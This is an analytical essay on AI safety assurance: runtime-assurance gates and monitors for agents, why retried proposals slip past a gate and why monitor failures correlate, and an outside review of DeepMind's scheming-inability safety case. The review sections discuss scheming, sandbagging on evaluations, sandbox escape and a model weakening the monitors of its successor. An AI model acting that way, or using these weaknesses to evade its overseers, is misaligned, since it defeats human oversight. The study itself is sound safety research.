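Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0 to level 7. When a company has a second model grade answers against its document, the document is a level 2 specification, written in natural language and interpreted by an AI that nobody fully understands. Two such graders may read "serious help" differently, and a proof cannot start from a phrase without a fixed meaning. A related complaint in the defence of guaranteed safe AI is that when a model is trained on a written constitution, nobody can tell exactly how the text translates into behaviour.

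Because the constitution and the Model Spec are written in natural language, they apply to conversations about anything, including most of the uses that formal specifications cannot reach. They are also easier for the public to criticise. A nurse can read a rule about medical advice and point out what is wrong with it, but few people can read a formula in probabilistic logic. This weakens Dalrymple and colleagues' argument that explicit specifications would allow democratic oversight.

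Developers can use both code and prose by moving the rules that a program can check into code. For example, they can move "Do not delete files outside the project folder" into code. "Do not delete anything the user would miss" is closer to what the user wants, but it has to stay in prose because a program can't check it.

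## Runtime assurance, from flight control to AI agents

In runtime assurance, a simple, trusted component checks a complex one during operation and overrides it when needed. For example, a program can block an AI agent from deleting files outside a folder. Engineers use runtime assurance when they cannot verify the complex component, so it seems well suited to neural networks. It also depends less on test results, because the check applies to whatever the system does in real use.

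### Switching before it is too late

The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues described in the 1990s as a way to upgrade control software while a system was running. It has three parts:

- An advanced controller performs well, but nobody has verified it.
- A baseline controller is simple enough to verify. It keeps the system safe and may do little else.
- A decision module, also verified, passes on the advanced controller's commands or switches to the baseline controller.

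The hard part is timing the switch to the baseline controller. A car heading for a wall passes a point, well before it hits, after which braking can't prevent the crash. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, call the states before that point the recoverable region. The region contains no unsafe states, and if the baseline controller takes over anywhere inside it, the system stays inside it from then on. The decision module therefore has to switch before a command from the advanced controller takes the system out of the region.

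Suppose the baseline controller of a car simply brakes at a = 5 m/s². From a speed v, the car needs a distance of

v² / (2a)

to stop, which at 20 m/s is 400/10 = 40 metres. If the decision module checks ten times a second and the car holds its speed between checks, it travels another 2 metres before the next one. The module must therefore switch by the time the car is 42 metres from the wall.

The module needs a bound on what the advanced controller's commands can do within one cycle, but not a model of how the controller chooses them. If the car could accelerate at 3 m/s² between checks, the limit would rise to about 43.2 metres. The module also needs an accurate value for braking. If rain halves the braking to 2.5 m/s², the limit is 82 metres, and a module set for a dry road will switch 40 metres too late.

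### Aircraft that pull themselves up

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they lose consciousness in a hard turn, become disoriented or focus too long on a target. US Air Force F-16s had 34 such accidents between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths, according to a count quoted by DefenceTalk.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has protected F-16s since late 2014. The pilot acts as the advanced controller. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the software predicts a collision using precise navigation, data on the aircraft's performance and a digital map of the terrain. At the last moment, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot doesn't have to do anything but can override the system.

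Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and a speaker quoted in The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) counted 15 people. Neither the company nor the laboratory dates its count, which may explain some of the difference. All the figures refer to people who were about to hit the ground in real flights, which is much stronger evidence than a simulation. The laboratory says the system can prevent 98 per cent of these F-16 crashes. In May 2026 the Air Force was still expanding and upgrading it.

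If Auto GCAS pulled up too early, it would get in the way of low flying, and pilots might stop trusting it. The U.S. Air Force therefore wanted it to activate only when a collision would otherwise happen. Waiting that long requires predicting precisely what the recovery can achieve. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two ways to decide when to intervene. An explicit monitor compares the current state with a safe region that engineers worked out in advance. An implicit monitor, the kind Auto GCAS uses, calculates during operation where the backup controller would take the system from its current state.

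Runtime assurance is unusually well suited to preventing F-16s from hitting the ground, because the terrain is fixed and mapped, engineers know how the aircraft responds to its controls, and pulling up is the right response almost everywhere.

### Putting neural networks behind the switch

In the original Simplex design, once the system switched to the baseline controller, the advanced controller stayed off until someone turned it back on. Phan and colleagues' version, Neural Simplex, retrains the advanced controller, a neural network, while the baseline controller is in charge, and returns control to it when that is safe. During retraining, the network keeps proposing commands, which the system does not carry out. A simulator works out what each command would have done, and the training penalises those that would have taken the system out of the recoverable region.

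They tried this on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. In 10,000 runs, the decision module took over in 456, which gave the network about 71,000 rounds of retraining. They then tested the network from 1,000 starting points. Retraining cut the number of runs in which it would have triggered a switch from 100 to 8, and raised the number in which it reached the target from 865 to 970.

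How the system corrects the network matters a great deal. In a separate experiment with a balancing pendulum, Phan and colleagues replaced each unsafe command with a safe one and trained the network on the replacement. Every one of 1,000 test runs then ended in an unrecoverable command. When they penalised the unsafe command instead, none did. A network trained with such a system can evidently become dependent on it without anyone noticing, because the system prevents the failures that would reveal the dependence.

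Phan and colleagues also simulated an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes to keep their blood glucose between 4 and 11 mmol/L. It cannot remove insulin it has delivered, and its most drastic safety measure is to turn off the pump. The decision module therefore simulates what would happen with the pump off, and switches before a dose that would let glucose fall too low. A deliberately undertrained network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs, and in none after retraining. The patient was a simplified mathematical model, so the result shows that the method can handle an irreversible action if the predictions are good, but not that it is ready for a real patient.

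Simplex normally needs a verified baseline controller, which can be hard to build. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removed the need to verify it. At each step, the baseline controller proposes a plan that begins with the advanced controller's next command. The decision module simulates the plan and accepts it only if the system would remain safe indefinitely. Otherwise, it continues with the last plan it accepted. So if the system starts with a safe plan, it stays safe however bad both controllers are.

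Mehmood and colleagues tested Black-Box Simplex on simulated F-16s flying towards each other across a circle. The baseline controller used neural networks derived from an ACAS X collision-avoidance system for drones, which engineers had designed mainly for pairs of aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks on their own let two pass within 175 feet of each other. Black-Box Simplex kept all three at least 1,602 feet apart, and the required minimum was 1,500. With 15 aircraft, the smallest gap was 1,500.5 feet, and the aircraft formed something like a roundabout without being programmed to do so.

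The design also interfered less. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but sent the aircraft on wide detours that kept them at least 5,342 feet apart. Black-Box Simplex let them pass as close as 1,600 feet. These results depend on an accurate simulation of the aircraft that runs much faster than real time. Instead of verifying the baseline controller, engineers now have to get that simulation right and prove that a plan is safe forever.

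### When the model behind a gate can change

Developers of AI agents use a similar arrangement. A language model proposes an action, such as running a command or changing a setting, and a gate allows it, blocks it or hands over to a fallback. This is attractive because the safety argument can be about the gate instead of the model. Companies replace their models every few months, and a developer would not have to repeat the argument for each new one.

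Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, worked out conditions under which this promise holds. Their paper, from September, sets three:

- The model has no route to the outside world except through the gate.
- The gate works out a set of permitted actions, and the whole set is safe. The model's own statements must not loosen the check. For example, the gate must not waive it because the model reports high confidence.
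- The designers have shown that the fallback will keep the system safe when it takes over.

If these hold, the chance that the system breaks its safety rule at any point in T steps is at most

Γ + (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) + η

Γ is the chance that the gate's estimate of the situation is ever wrong, for example about which server is live. Each ε is the chance that the gate's calculation goes wrong at that step, and η is the remaining risk in the designers' argument about the fallback. The gate blocks a worse model more often, but the limit stays the same even if someone swaps in a hostile model during a run, because the sum has no term for the model.

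The ε terms are zero if the gate's calculation involves no randomness and permits only actions that are safe in every situation it cannot rule out. If each term is instead 0.1 per cent, they add up to 100 per cent after 1,000 steps, so the limit no longer guarantees anything.

Many gates do not work out a safe set. They test each proposed action separately, often with a learned model, and have a known chance α of passing an unsafe one. Wan and colleagues show why this breaks the promise. An agent that meets a refusal usually tries something else, and some systems generate several options and use the first that passes. If the gate's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of k unsafe proposals gets through is

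1 − (1 − α)ᵏ

With α at 5 per cent, this probability is 40 per cent for 10 proposals and 92 per cent for 50. This can happen without any bad intent on the agent's part. The developer measured the error rate for one proposal, but retrying selects for the gate's mistakes. If the gate makes the same mistake every time, retrying does not raise the probability. In the worst case, the error rates add up, reaching 50 per cent for 10 proposals. With a safe set, the number of attempts does not matter, because retrying does not change whether the set contains an unsafe action.

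A developer who cannot define such a set could at least limit the number of attempts and account for their combined risk. If an agent gets 10 attempts before a person has to step in, and the gate passes an unsafe proposal at most 0.5 per cent of the time, the chance that it passes at least one is at most 5 per cent, whether or not the errors are independent.

### What the gate cannot see

Wan and colleagues also proved a limit that no gate can escape. Take an action that is safe in one situation and unsafe in another. Let α be the chance that the gate permits it when it is unsafe, β the chance that the gate refuses it when it is safe, and δ a measure from 0 to 1 of how different the two situations look to the gate. Then

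α + β + δ ≥ 1

Suppose an agent tries to delete an old backup, which is harmless if another copy exists and disastrous if none does. If the available information barely distinguishes these situations, with δ at 0.1, any gate that relies on it must refuse at least 89 per cent of harmless deletions to keep α to 1 per cent.

The designers can give the gate more information, such as a list of verified copies. They can also restrict the agent to actions that are safe either way, like moving the backup to cheaper storage, or arrange the system so that the dangerous situation cannot arise.

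The paper is purely mathematical, with no experiments on real agents, and it assumes that someone can specify which actions are safe in each situation. Specifying them is most of the problem for an AI agent, whereas for a car they follow from the physics of braking.

### A panel of models that approves infrastructure changes

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) presents a gate for agents that manage cloud computing systems. In one example, an agent that needs to free disk space finds a folder of backups labelled "active". It takes the label to mean that the backups are in progress and decides to delete them, but they are the only copies that could be used to restore the database. Ordinary access controls would allow the deletion because the agent has permission to delete files and the command is valid.

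In He and Yu's design, the agent submits a precise description of each proposed change, with supporting evidence, but cannot make the change itself. The system scores the possible consequences by the worst single factor, so a deletion that nobody can undo counts as risky even if the data are not sensitive. Missing evidence raises the score. A panel of two, four or seven AI reviewers then votes, with more reviewers for riskier changes. The reviewers have different roles, such as database administrator or security auditor, and run on models from different families. Each works in an isolated environment with no power to make changes, and some can veto a proposed change. A separate program checks the signed votes before making the change.

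He and Yu tested the design on invented scenarios, some of them based on public incidents:

| Who or what checks the change | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The agent that proposed it | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| A panel that runs on one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| A panel of different models and roles | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The diverse panel typically took between 1.45 and 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk. The improvement is large, but the comparison is not entirely fair. The single-model panel used only a compact, fast model, while the diverse panel also had access to two frontier models, so better reviewers may explain some of the difference. He and Yu also designed the system, wrote the scenarios and checked the labels themselves. The 0.3 per cent comes from 120 unsafe scenarios, each repeated five times. By the rule of three, even with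 no failures in 120 independent scenarios, a failure rate of 2.5 per cent would still be plausible.

He and Yu can prove that no change can happen without valid votes, provided the final program works and nobody steals its keys. This holds for any agent, so changing the model does not affect it. They treat the 0.3 per cent as only an estimate. A new model might make different mistakes from those in the scenarios, and the reviewers might be worse at spotting them.

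The panel also judges one proposal at a time, the pattern Wan and colleagues warn about. If the panel's errors were independent, an agent that submitted 100 different unsafe changes would have about a 26 per cent chance of getting at least one approved. A company using this design would need to count refusals and call a person after a few.

### What general agents lack

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards for tasks in which producing a result is difficult but checking it is simpler. They also point out that a guard can often work from a few outside measurements. The operators of a nuclear reactor can keep it safe by watching flows, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity, without a detailed picture of the core. The systems in this section differ widely in how well they meet these conditions:

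| System | What the guard can measure | What the fallback does |
|---|---|---|
| Rover | Speed and distance to obstacles | Brakes |
| F-16 | Flight path and height above the terrain | Rolls level and pulls up |
| Artificial pancreas | Blood glucose | Turns off the pump |
| Cloud agent | Permissions, settings and existing backups | Leaves the system as it was |
| Email assistant | Recipients and attachments, but not whether the message will mislead | Holds the draft, and can do nothing once it is sent |

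A general agent has no equivalent of the distance to the wall. Code can reliably enforce limits on measurable quantities, such as how much money the agent has spent, but nobody can calculate how close a series of emails has come to ruining a negotiation. Bensalem and colleagues note that shielding, a method that corrects a learning system's unsafe actions, requires a known model of how actions change the environment. Designers do not have such a model for most of what a language-model agent does.

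Finding a safe fallback is also a problem for AI agents. A car can brake, but an email can't be stopped once it is sent, so the check has to come first, as it does with an insulin dose. Developers can gain some time by holding outgoing messages for ten minutes or moving deleted files to a recoverable folder. Even refusing to act can do harm, because blocking an agent that is trying to contain a cyberattack leaves the attacker in the system.

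Checking may also be as hard as the task itself. A program can quickly confirm that a payment has approval or that a proof is valid. But a reviewer judging whether a legal letter will damage the client's case needs much the same knowledge as the person who wrote it. The gate then has to contain another capable model, and the developer again has to work out how to trust a complex component that nobody fully understands.

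Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single gate is enough, because the relevant information arrives at different times. A gate can compare a plan with the user's instructions before the agent starts, but nothing can check the state of the world until later, or how an action is going until it is under way. They therefore propose a separate check at each stage. They cite a test of 16 agents in which none scored above 60 per cent for safety. The agents scored 30.4 per cent for the safety of their actions, compared with 68.4 per cent for the safety of what they wrote. They acknowledge that these scores are consistent with their argument but don't prove it.

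Simplex is easier to apply where a foundation model helps run a physical machine, because the monitor can again use speed and distance. Zheng and colleagues propose it for vehicles and drones. In their design, the model helps interpret the surroundings and suggest actions but never controls the machine directly, and a verified controller takes over if the monitor detects danger.

### Why a second check may miss the same things

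Two checks that each miss 10 per cent of unsafe actions will together miss only 1 per cent if their failures are independent. But they may fail together, as the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment did.

This can happen even if the two checks never interact. Suppose that, of 1,000 unsafe actions, 800 are easy to spot and 200 are hard. Each check catches all the easy ones and half of the hard ones, so it misses 100, or 10 per cent of the total. If the checks fail independently on each hard action, both miss a quarter of the 200, which is 50 actions, or 5 per cent of the total. Adding the second check therefore halves the failures, whereas multiplying the two 10 per cent miss rates would give 1 per cent, a cut of 90 per cent.

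Monitors built on the same language model are likely to have even more correlated failures. They were trained on the same data and share the same weaknesses, so a folder name that misleads one will probably mislead the others. He and Yu estimated the effect by recombining their reviewers' results with different degrees of correlation. When failures were independent, the diverse panel approved 0.1 per cent of unsafe changes and the single-model panel 4.9 per cent. When failures were fully correlated, the figures rose to 8.4 and 21.0 per cent.

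Models from different companies may still share training data, so buying from several suppliers does not guarantee independence. Giving reviewers different instructions also helps. When He and Yu gave all the reviewers in the panel the same generic role, unsafe approvals rose from 0.3 to 14.8 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that diverse components in general almost certainly make a system more reliable, but that it is very hard to say by how much. So a developer has good reason to add a second monitor, but much less reason to claim a specific failure rate because of it.

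A monitor that reads a model's internal activity, instead of its words and actions, might fail in different ways from one that reads text. Monitoring internal activity is becoming more important as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate internal activity into text, but its interpretability team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

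Internal monitors can still be worth having as a secondary check. To find out how much they add, a developer could plant known faults and count how many both the internal monitor and the text monitor miss. Multiplying the monitors' separate error rates can't replace this count, because it doesn't measure how often they miss the same faults.

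## An outside review of a frontier safety case

Even a well-measured pair of monitors is only one piece of evidence, which a safety case has to combine with the hazard analysis, the operating limits and the test results. Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025. In April 2026, a group of outside reviewers, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, found gaps in nearly every part of it, which they describe in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Some of the gaps come from how DeepMind wrote the case, while others would be a problem for anyone writing one for a frontier model.

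### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Regulatory reform*, by the consultancy Risktec, traces safety cases to Britain's Nuclear Installations Act 1965. The operator of a licensed nuclear site must produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and the regulator assesses it.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for inspectors, *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), lets operators choose the format of a safety case but asks for a clear trail "from safety claims through arguments to evidence". A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false. Evidence can be a measurement, a test result or a proof. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

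For the 100-litre water tank whose controller shuts the valve at 80 litres, a small safety case might look like this:

- **Claim:** the tank in this building will not overflow.
- **Argument:** the controller reads the level once a minute, and an open valve lets in at most 10 litres a minute, so the level cannot pass 100 litres between readings.
- **Evidence:** the mathematical proof, a measurement of the flow through the pipe, and a recent check of the level sensor.

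A defeater is a recorded doubt that, if it holds, undermines a step of the case. Some defeaters are reasons to think a claim is false, such as a report that the tank overflowed last winter. Others break the link between the evidence and the claim. If a plumber replaced the pipe after the engineers measured the flow, the measurement may be accurate and still not be evidence about the tank as it is now. The engineers can answer a defeater by finding new evidence, changing the tank, or narrowing the claim. If they leave it open, they have to assess the remaining risk, and somebody has to accept it.

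Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby, makes the search for defeaters central. It aims for a case in which no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Reviewers who use it may also write a counter-case, a structured argument that the original case fails.

British inspectors expect a valid safety case at every stage of a plant's life, from design to decommissioning. The case consists mostly of intentions and principles at the design stage, but needs detailed evidence and analysis by the time the plant operates. Starting the case this early means that engineers who cannot see how to support a claim can still change the design.

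### How the Nimrod's safety case became paperwork

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, then exploded. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had reached a very hot pipe in a bay that had no fire-suppression system.

The aircraft's makers and the Ministry of Defence had completed its safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led the official inquiry. In the summary of its report, republished as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful one would have prevented the accident.

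BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the work. It left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", and the fire hazard from the hot pipe was in both groups. BAE deliberately did not tell the ministry how many hazards it had left that way. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully, and later graded the fire hazard "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years.

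Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, added that nobody at the Nimrods' home base had helped to write the safety case and very few people there knew it existed. He also listed faults he had found in military safety cases generally. The writers gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked that people had followed the process but did not ask whether the conclusions were right. Worst of all, the writers set out to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe.

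The Nimrod case failed despite having a list of hazards, an independent adviser and a formal sign-off. Each participant relied on somebody else to do the thinking. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable. He recommended that the armed forces write their own, with the help of the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and rename them "risk cases". According to Feakins and colleagues, the ministry has since reviewed and rejected risk cases.

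### From reactors to AI models

Clymer and colleagues proposed safety cases for frontier AI in March 2024, citing the method's use in six British industries as a reason to adopt it. They focused on catastrophes, which they defined as billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths, and on whether a developer could safely deploy a model for a set period. In October, Buhl and colleagues proposed a somewhat broader scope that included a model helping someone make a weapon. Researchers at the UK's AI Safety Institute have since drafted outline cases for others to build on.

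Some of these outlines argue that safeguards would stop a model that tried to do harm. Others argue that the model could not do the harm even if it tried, which is called an inability case. A developer who makes an inability case does not need to prove that the model is aligned, which nobody knows how to do. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, partly because the accidents they are meant to prevent are rare.

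### DeepMind's argument

Mary Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind wrote an inability case. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
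2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

Stealth is the ability to act against the wishes of one's overseers without their noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and how people are using it, and its ability to use that knowledge. The argument is that the harm requires enough of both, that the model lacks enough of at least one, and that the harm therefore cannot happen. The logic is valid, so a critic has to dispute a premise.

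DeepMind defended the stealth requirement by comparing AI with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to do either. For the awareness requirement, DeepMind cited expert consensus.

DeepMind supported the second premise with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, which required the model to conceal something or to work out facts about its own situation and act on them. Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly did poorly. DeepMind also recorded several defeaters of its own, such as the possibility that an AI might act too fast for its overseers or do worse on the tests than it could. The company still expected the case to hold for the near future, including for the model's immediate successors within four months.

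### What the reviewers could not find out

Six people each worked on the review about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months. They had experience in safety engineering, machine learning and AI governance, but some had never worked on a safety case. Bloomfield, who helped create Assurance 2.0, was a co-author.

The reviewers could not tell what decision the safety case was meant to support. Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card, the model's public documentation, cites the case, but DeepMind's safety framework describes its own approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers held the case to the standard for a real deployment decision, which is demanding for what may have been a research paper, though the citation in the model card gives them some justification.

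DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". In another paper it described such harm as "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers therefore had to set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

They also had no description of the system. An AI model can run alone, or with tools, stored memories and permission to execute code, and each addition changes what it can do. DeepMind specified "internal deployment" but didn't say whether that meant its own staff or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use. It also didn't describe who would oversee the model or how quickly they could stop it.

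The case had no firm expiry conditions either. DeepMind was working to make its models more capable, whereas a reactor does not usually gain new abilities after its safety case is complete. Planning, understanding other people's beliefs and keeping track of a situation make an assistant more useful, but they also help with scheming. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to state which changes or observations would invalidate the case.

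The main claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", was also broader than the argument, because it covers far more than scheming. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad wording deliberately, because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm from a misaligned model whether or not the model schemed.

### Does severe harm require stealth?

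To challenge the first premise, the reviewers looked for cases in which ordinary people under ordinary oversight had done severe harm. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers cite an estimate of at least $2 billion in losses in the UK alone. In August 2012 a coding mistake at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and led to losses of over $460 million. In both cases people had access to a powerful system and the usual controls failed, without anyone having to hide anything.

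Knight Capital is a poor example, because its losses were less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. CrowdStrike's outage passes the threshold, but it was an accident, and DeepMind's argument concerns deliberate sabotage by a model. A saboteur has to find a harmful change that code reviewers will approve, rather than stumble on one as a careless programmer can. The outage still weakens the premise, since it shows that a single ordinary change can do enormous damage. A model that submits thousands of changes will have many chances to get a harmful one through.

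A better example appears only in an appendix. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion after one of its traders hid unauthorised bets. The trader acted deliberately and covertly, but the reviewers do not think this required the stealth of a top human.

DeepMind's comparison with employees has other weaknesses. An AI may produce more work than people can check, and many copies of a model may make the same mistake at once. Reviewers get tired and may come to trust a system that is usually right. If AI also helps write the software that monitors AI, a misaligned model could weaken the checks on its successor.

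### What the surroundings can supply

DeepMind tested the model largely in isolation. The reviewers drew up an example of how a company might deploy such a model, with eleven components that included the language model itself, the people giving it tasks, its memory, its tools and its monitors. DeepMind's tests covered only the language model.

This matters because the other components can supply what the model lacks. If a model cannot infer where it is running, its instructions may include that information. A model with little stealth may not need it if nobody is monitoring the model, or if each step looks harmless and only the combination does damage. A system could therefore be dangerous even if the model in it fails every test of stealth and awareness.

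In one of the reviewers' scenarios, a safety researcher tests an AI agent in an environment meant to be isolated, but mistakenly gives it internet access and a powerful account. The agent finds passwords and establishes itself outside the company. To do this, it would need hacking skill and long-term planning. Stealth and awareness would help but aren't necessary. Claude's break-ins during Anthropic's misconfigured cybersecurity tests were far less serious, but they show that this route to harm is realistic.

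### How much the tests showed

The reviewers asked whether each result was more likely if DeepMind's claim was true than if it was false. They judged that the tests moderately supported the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably do what the tests measured, but only weakly supported the broader claim that the model lacked the stealth and awareness that would matter in real use.

Nine of the eleven awareness tests measured essentially the same skill, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. A model could also fail the tests because it was bad at using tools or gave up too soon. Only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim, and two others counted weakly against it. In one of those two, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35 to 56 per cent of the time.

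Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, is a deeper problem. A model aware enough to recognise a test of awareness might fail it on purpose, and DeepMind could not tell its score from that of a model that lacked the ability. DeepMind had listed sandbagging as a possible defeater, but the reviewers found no measures against it. Evaluation awareness has become common in newer models, which makes this omission more serious for anyone reusing the argument.

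The reviewers developed these points into three counter-cases. They dispute the use of the tests in one and the reliance on human oversight in another. In the third, they argue that no set of test results could justify deployment without evidence about the company. An outsider would need to know that DeepMind deployed the same model it tested, that nobody had tampered with the tests, and that someone had the authority to stop a release. The reviewers argue only that DeepMind had not ruled out severe harm from Gemini 2.5 Pro, not that the model would cause it.

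### What outsiders added

The reviewers list 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already noted. DeepMind had mostly doubted its tests and its comparison between AI and people. The other ten mostly concern the scope of the claim, the system around the model and the evidence for oversight. An author who knows how a company works may leave such things out without noticing.

DeepMind deserves credit for publishing its own doubts, unlike BAE, which did not disclose its open hazards. But the case is incomplete under Assurance 2.0, because DeepMind neither resolved those doubts nor explained why the remaining risk was acceptable.

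Many of the review's main points came up when the six reviewers first read the paper, before they began their structured analysis. They also report that formally weighing the evidence was useful mainly as an exercise, and that the results were not directly useful. A company in a hurry could probably get much of the benefit by having a few experienced readers spend a week on its safety case, although it would miss the detailed routes to harm.

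DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review started and was able to comment on a draft, but the published review includes no reply from the company. The reviewers praise the case for its clear structure and for tests that DeepMind made public, and call it unusually explicit for a frontier developer. They write that the gaps in the case reflect the state of the field.

### Justifying a release or guiding a design

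Feakins and colleagues object to how AI researchers use safety cases in general. Researchers argued for borrowing the method because it had worked in other industries, but that argument no longer holds if they keep the name and leave out the practices that made it work. The main complaint is that AI researchers use safety cases to justify releasing a finished model, whereas engineers start the safety case along with the design and update it until the system goes out of service.

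Feakins and colleagues illustrate the alternative with a model that might help someone make a weapon. The developer could start by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. It could then train the model to refuse harmful requests, add further safeguards, and name a person who decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The developer would record each decision in the safety case when making it. The example is a sketch, and they have not tried it on a real model.

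The criticism is largely right. In its safety case, DeepMind explains why a finished model seemed harmless but says little about what the company did to make it so. Clymer and colleagues said, though, that developers could adapt their framework to decisions about whether to continue training, and Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss the rest of a model's life cycle.

It is less clear how far an AI developer could follow the nuclear example. A reactor designer can calculate how a thicker wall will affect the plant before anyone builds it, but an AI developer cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do from the training data they choose. Some of the evidence therefore has to wait until training is over. An inability case may also conflict with the product. If the case depends on the model having poor situational awareness, the developer has a reason to keep it poor, while customers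 will want it to improve.

### Arguing against an adversary

Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety group Redwood Research, thinks safety engineering is the wrong field to imitate. Its methods help people manage machines with a huge number of parts they understand, whereas an AI system may be a fairly simple arrangement around one component that nobody understands. The dangers that companies want to address also come from an adversary, either a malicious user or the AI itself. Engineers have experimented with making structured cases that a system is secure against attackers, but Shlegeris notes the practice is not well established.

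Some researchers reply that the absence of a good argument is a reason for concern, and that people should keep asking for one. In their view, alignment research exists largely to make such an argument possible. Others say that a company should have to show that its risks are acceptable whether or not it faces an adversary, and that the method can adapt. Shlegeris later conceded that a safety case might, in theory, establish that the AI is not an adversary.

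The objection applies to the evidence in DeepMind's safety case more than to its structure. The structure handles an adversary well enough, because it assumes that the model may be misaligned and covers what the model could do. But the evidence comes from tests taken by the suspected adversary, which could have faked its results in a way that a reactor valve cannot. Nuclear engineers do plan for deliberate attacks, but their attacker does not produce the test results in the safety case.

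### Whether companies will write them

Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood Research, doubts that companies will produce convincing safety cases when they matter most. Greenblatt considered a standard under which a company's activities carry less than a 0.25 per cent risk of existential catastrophe. He gave a company less than a 20 per cent chance of meeting that standard if AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work arrived within four years.

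One reason is that the company would have to protect the model from the most capable state hackers. Another is that it would have to rule out scheming. Greenblatt thinks that even unusually favourable evidence might leave a 3 per cent chance that the model was scheming. Further evidence or safeguards would have to cut that risk twelvefold to reach 0.25 per cent. These numbers are one person's judgement, but they illustrate how reassuring tests can fall far short of a strong safety case. Greenblatt also expects that a company unable to make its case would go ahead anyway, because a long pause would leave it unable to compete.

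Greenblatt also objects that writing a safety case may harm researchers' reasoning. Someone assigned to argue that a model is safe will tend to look for reasons that it is. Greenblatt would prefer companies to publish reports on the risks they find.

Feakins and colleagues answer that safety engineers have debated this danger for years, and that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development. Clymer reports the opposite effect from Greenblatt's. Thinking about safety cases made Clymer consider failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use. Clymer still thinks risk reports are the better approach for now, because safety cases take more work and it is harder to win political support for them.

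The Nimrod safety case supports Greenblatt's concern about reasoning. The people who wrote it assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and the formal process did not correct them. Renaming the document would not have helped much if the same people had made the same assumption. The DeepMind review suggests a more practical remedy, which is to give the case to people whose job is to prove it wrong. They need enough information to do so, but the six reviewers often had to guess.

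### What a better draft could fix

A useful test of each gap is whether DeepMind could have closed it in 2025 by writing a better case for the same model:

| Gap | Could a better draft close it? |
|---|---|
| Severe harm undefined | Yes, by choosing a number of deaths or an amount of money |
| No description of the system or its users | Yes, because DeepMind knew or could decide both |
| Open defeaters with no assessment of the risk | Partly, because some of the risks are hard to estimate |
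| No expiry conditions | Partly, by requiring a new case after each update, but a new way of using an old model can also reveal abilities |
| Little evidence that oversight works | Partly, by planting harmful changes and counting how many the staff catch |
| Tests that cannot distinguish inability from sandbagging | Only partly, because methods for drawing out hidden abilities can fail too |

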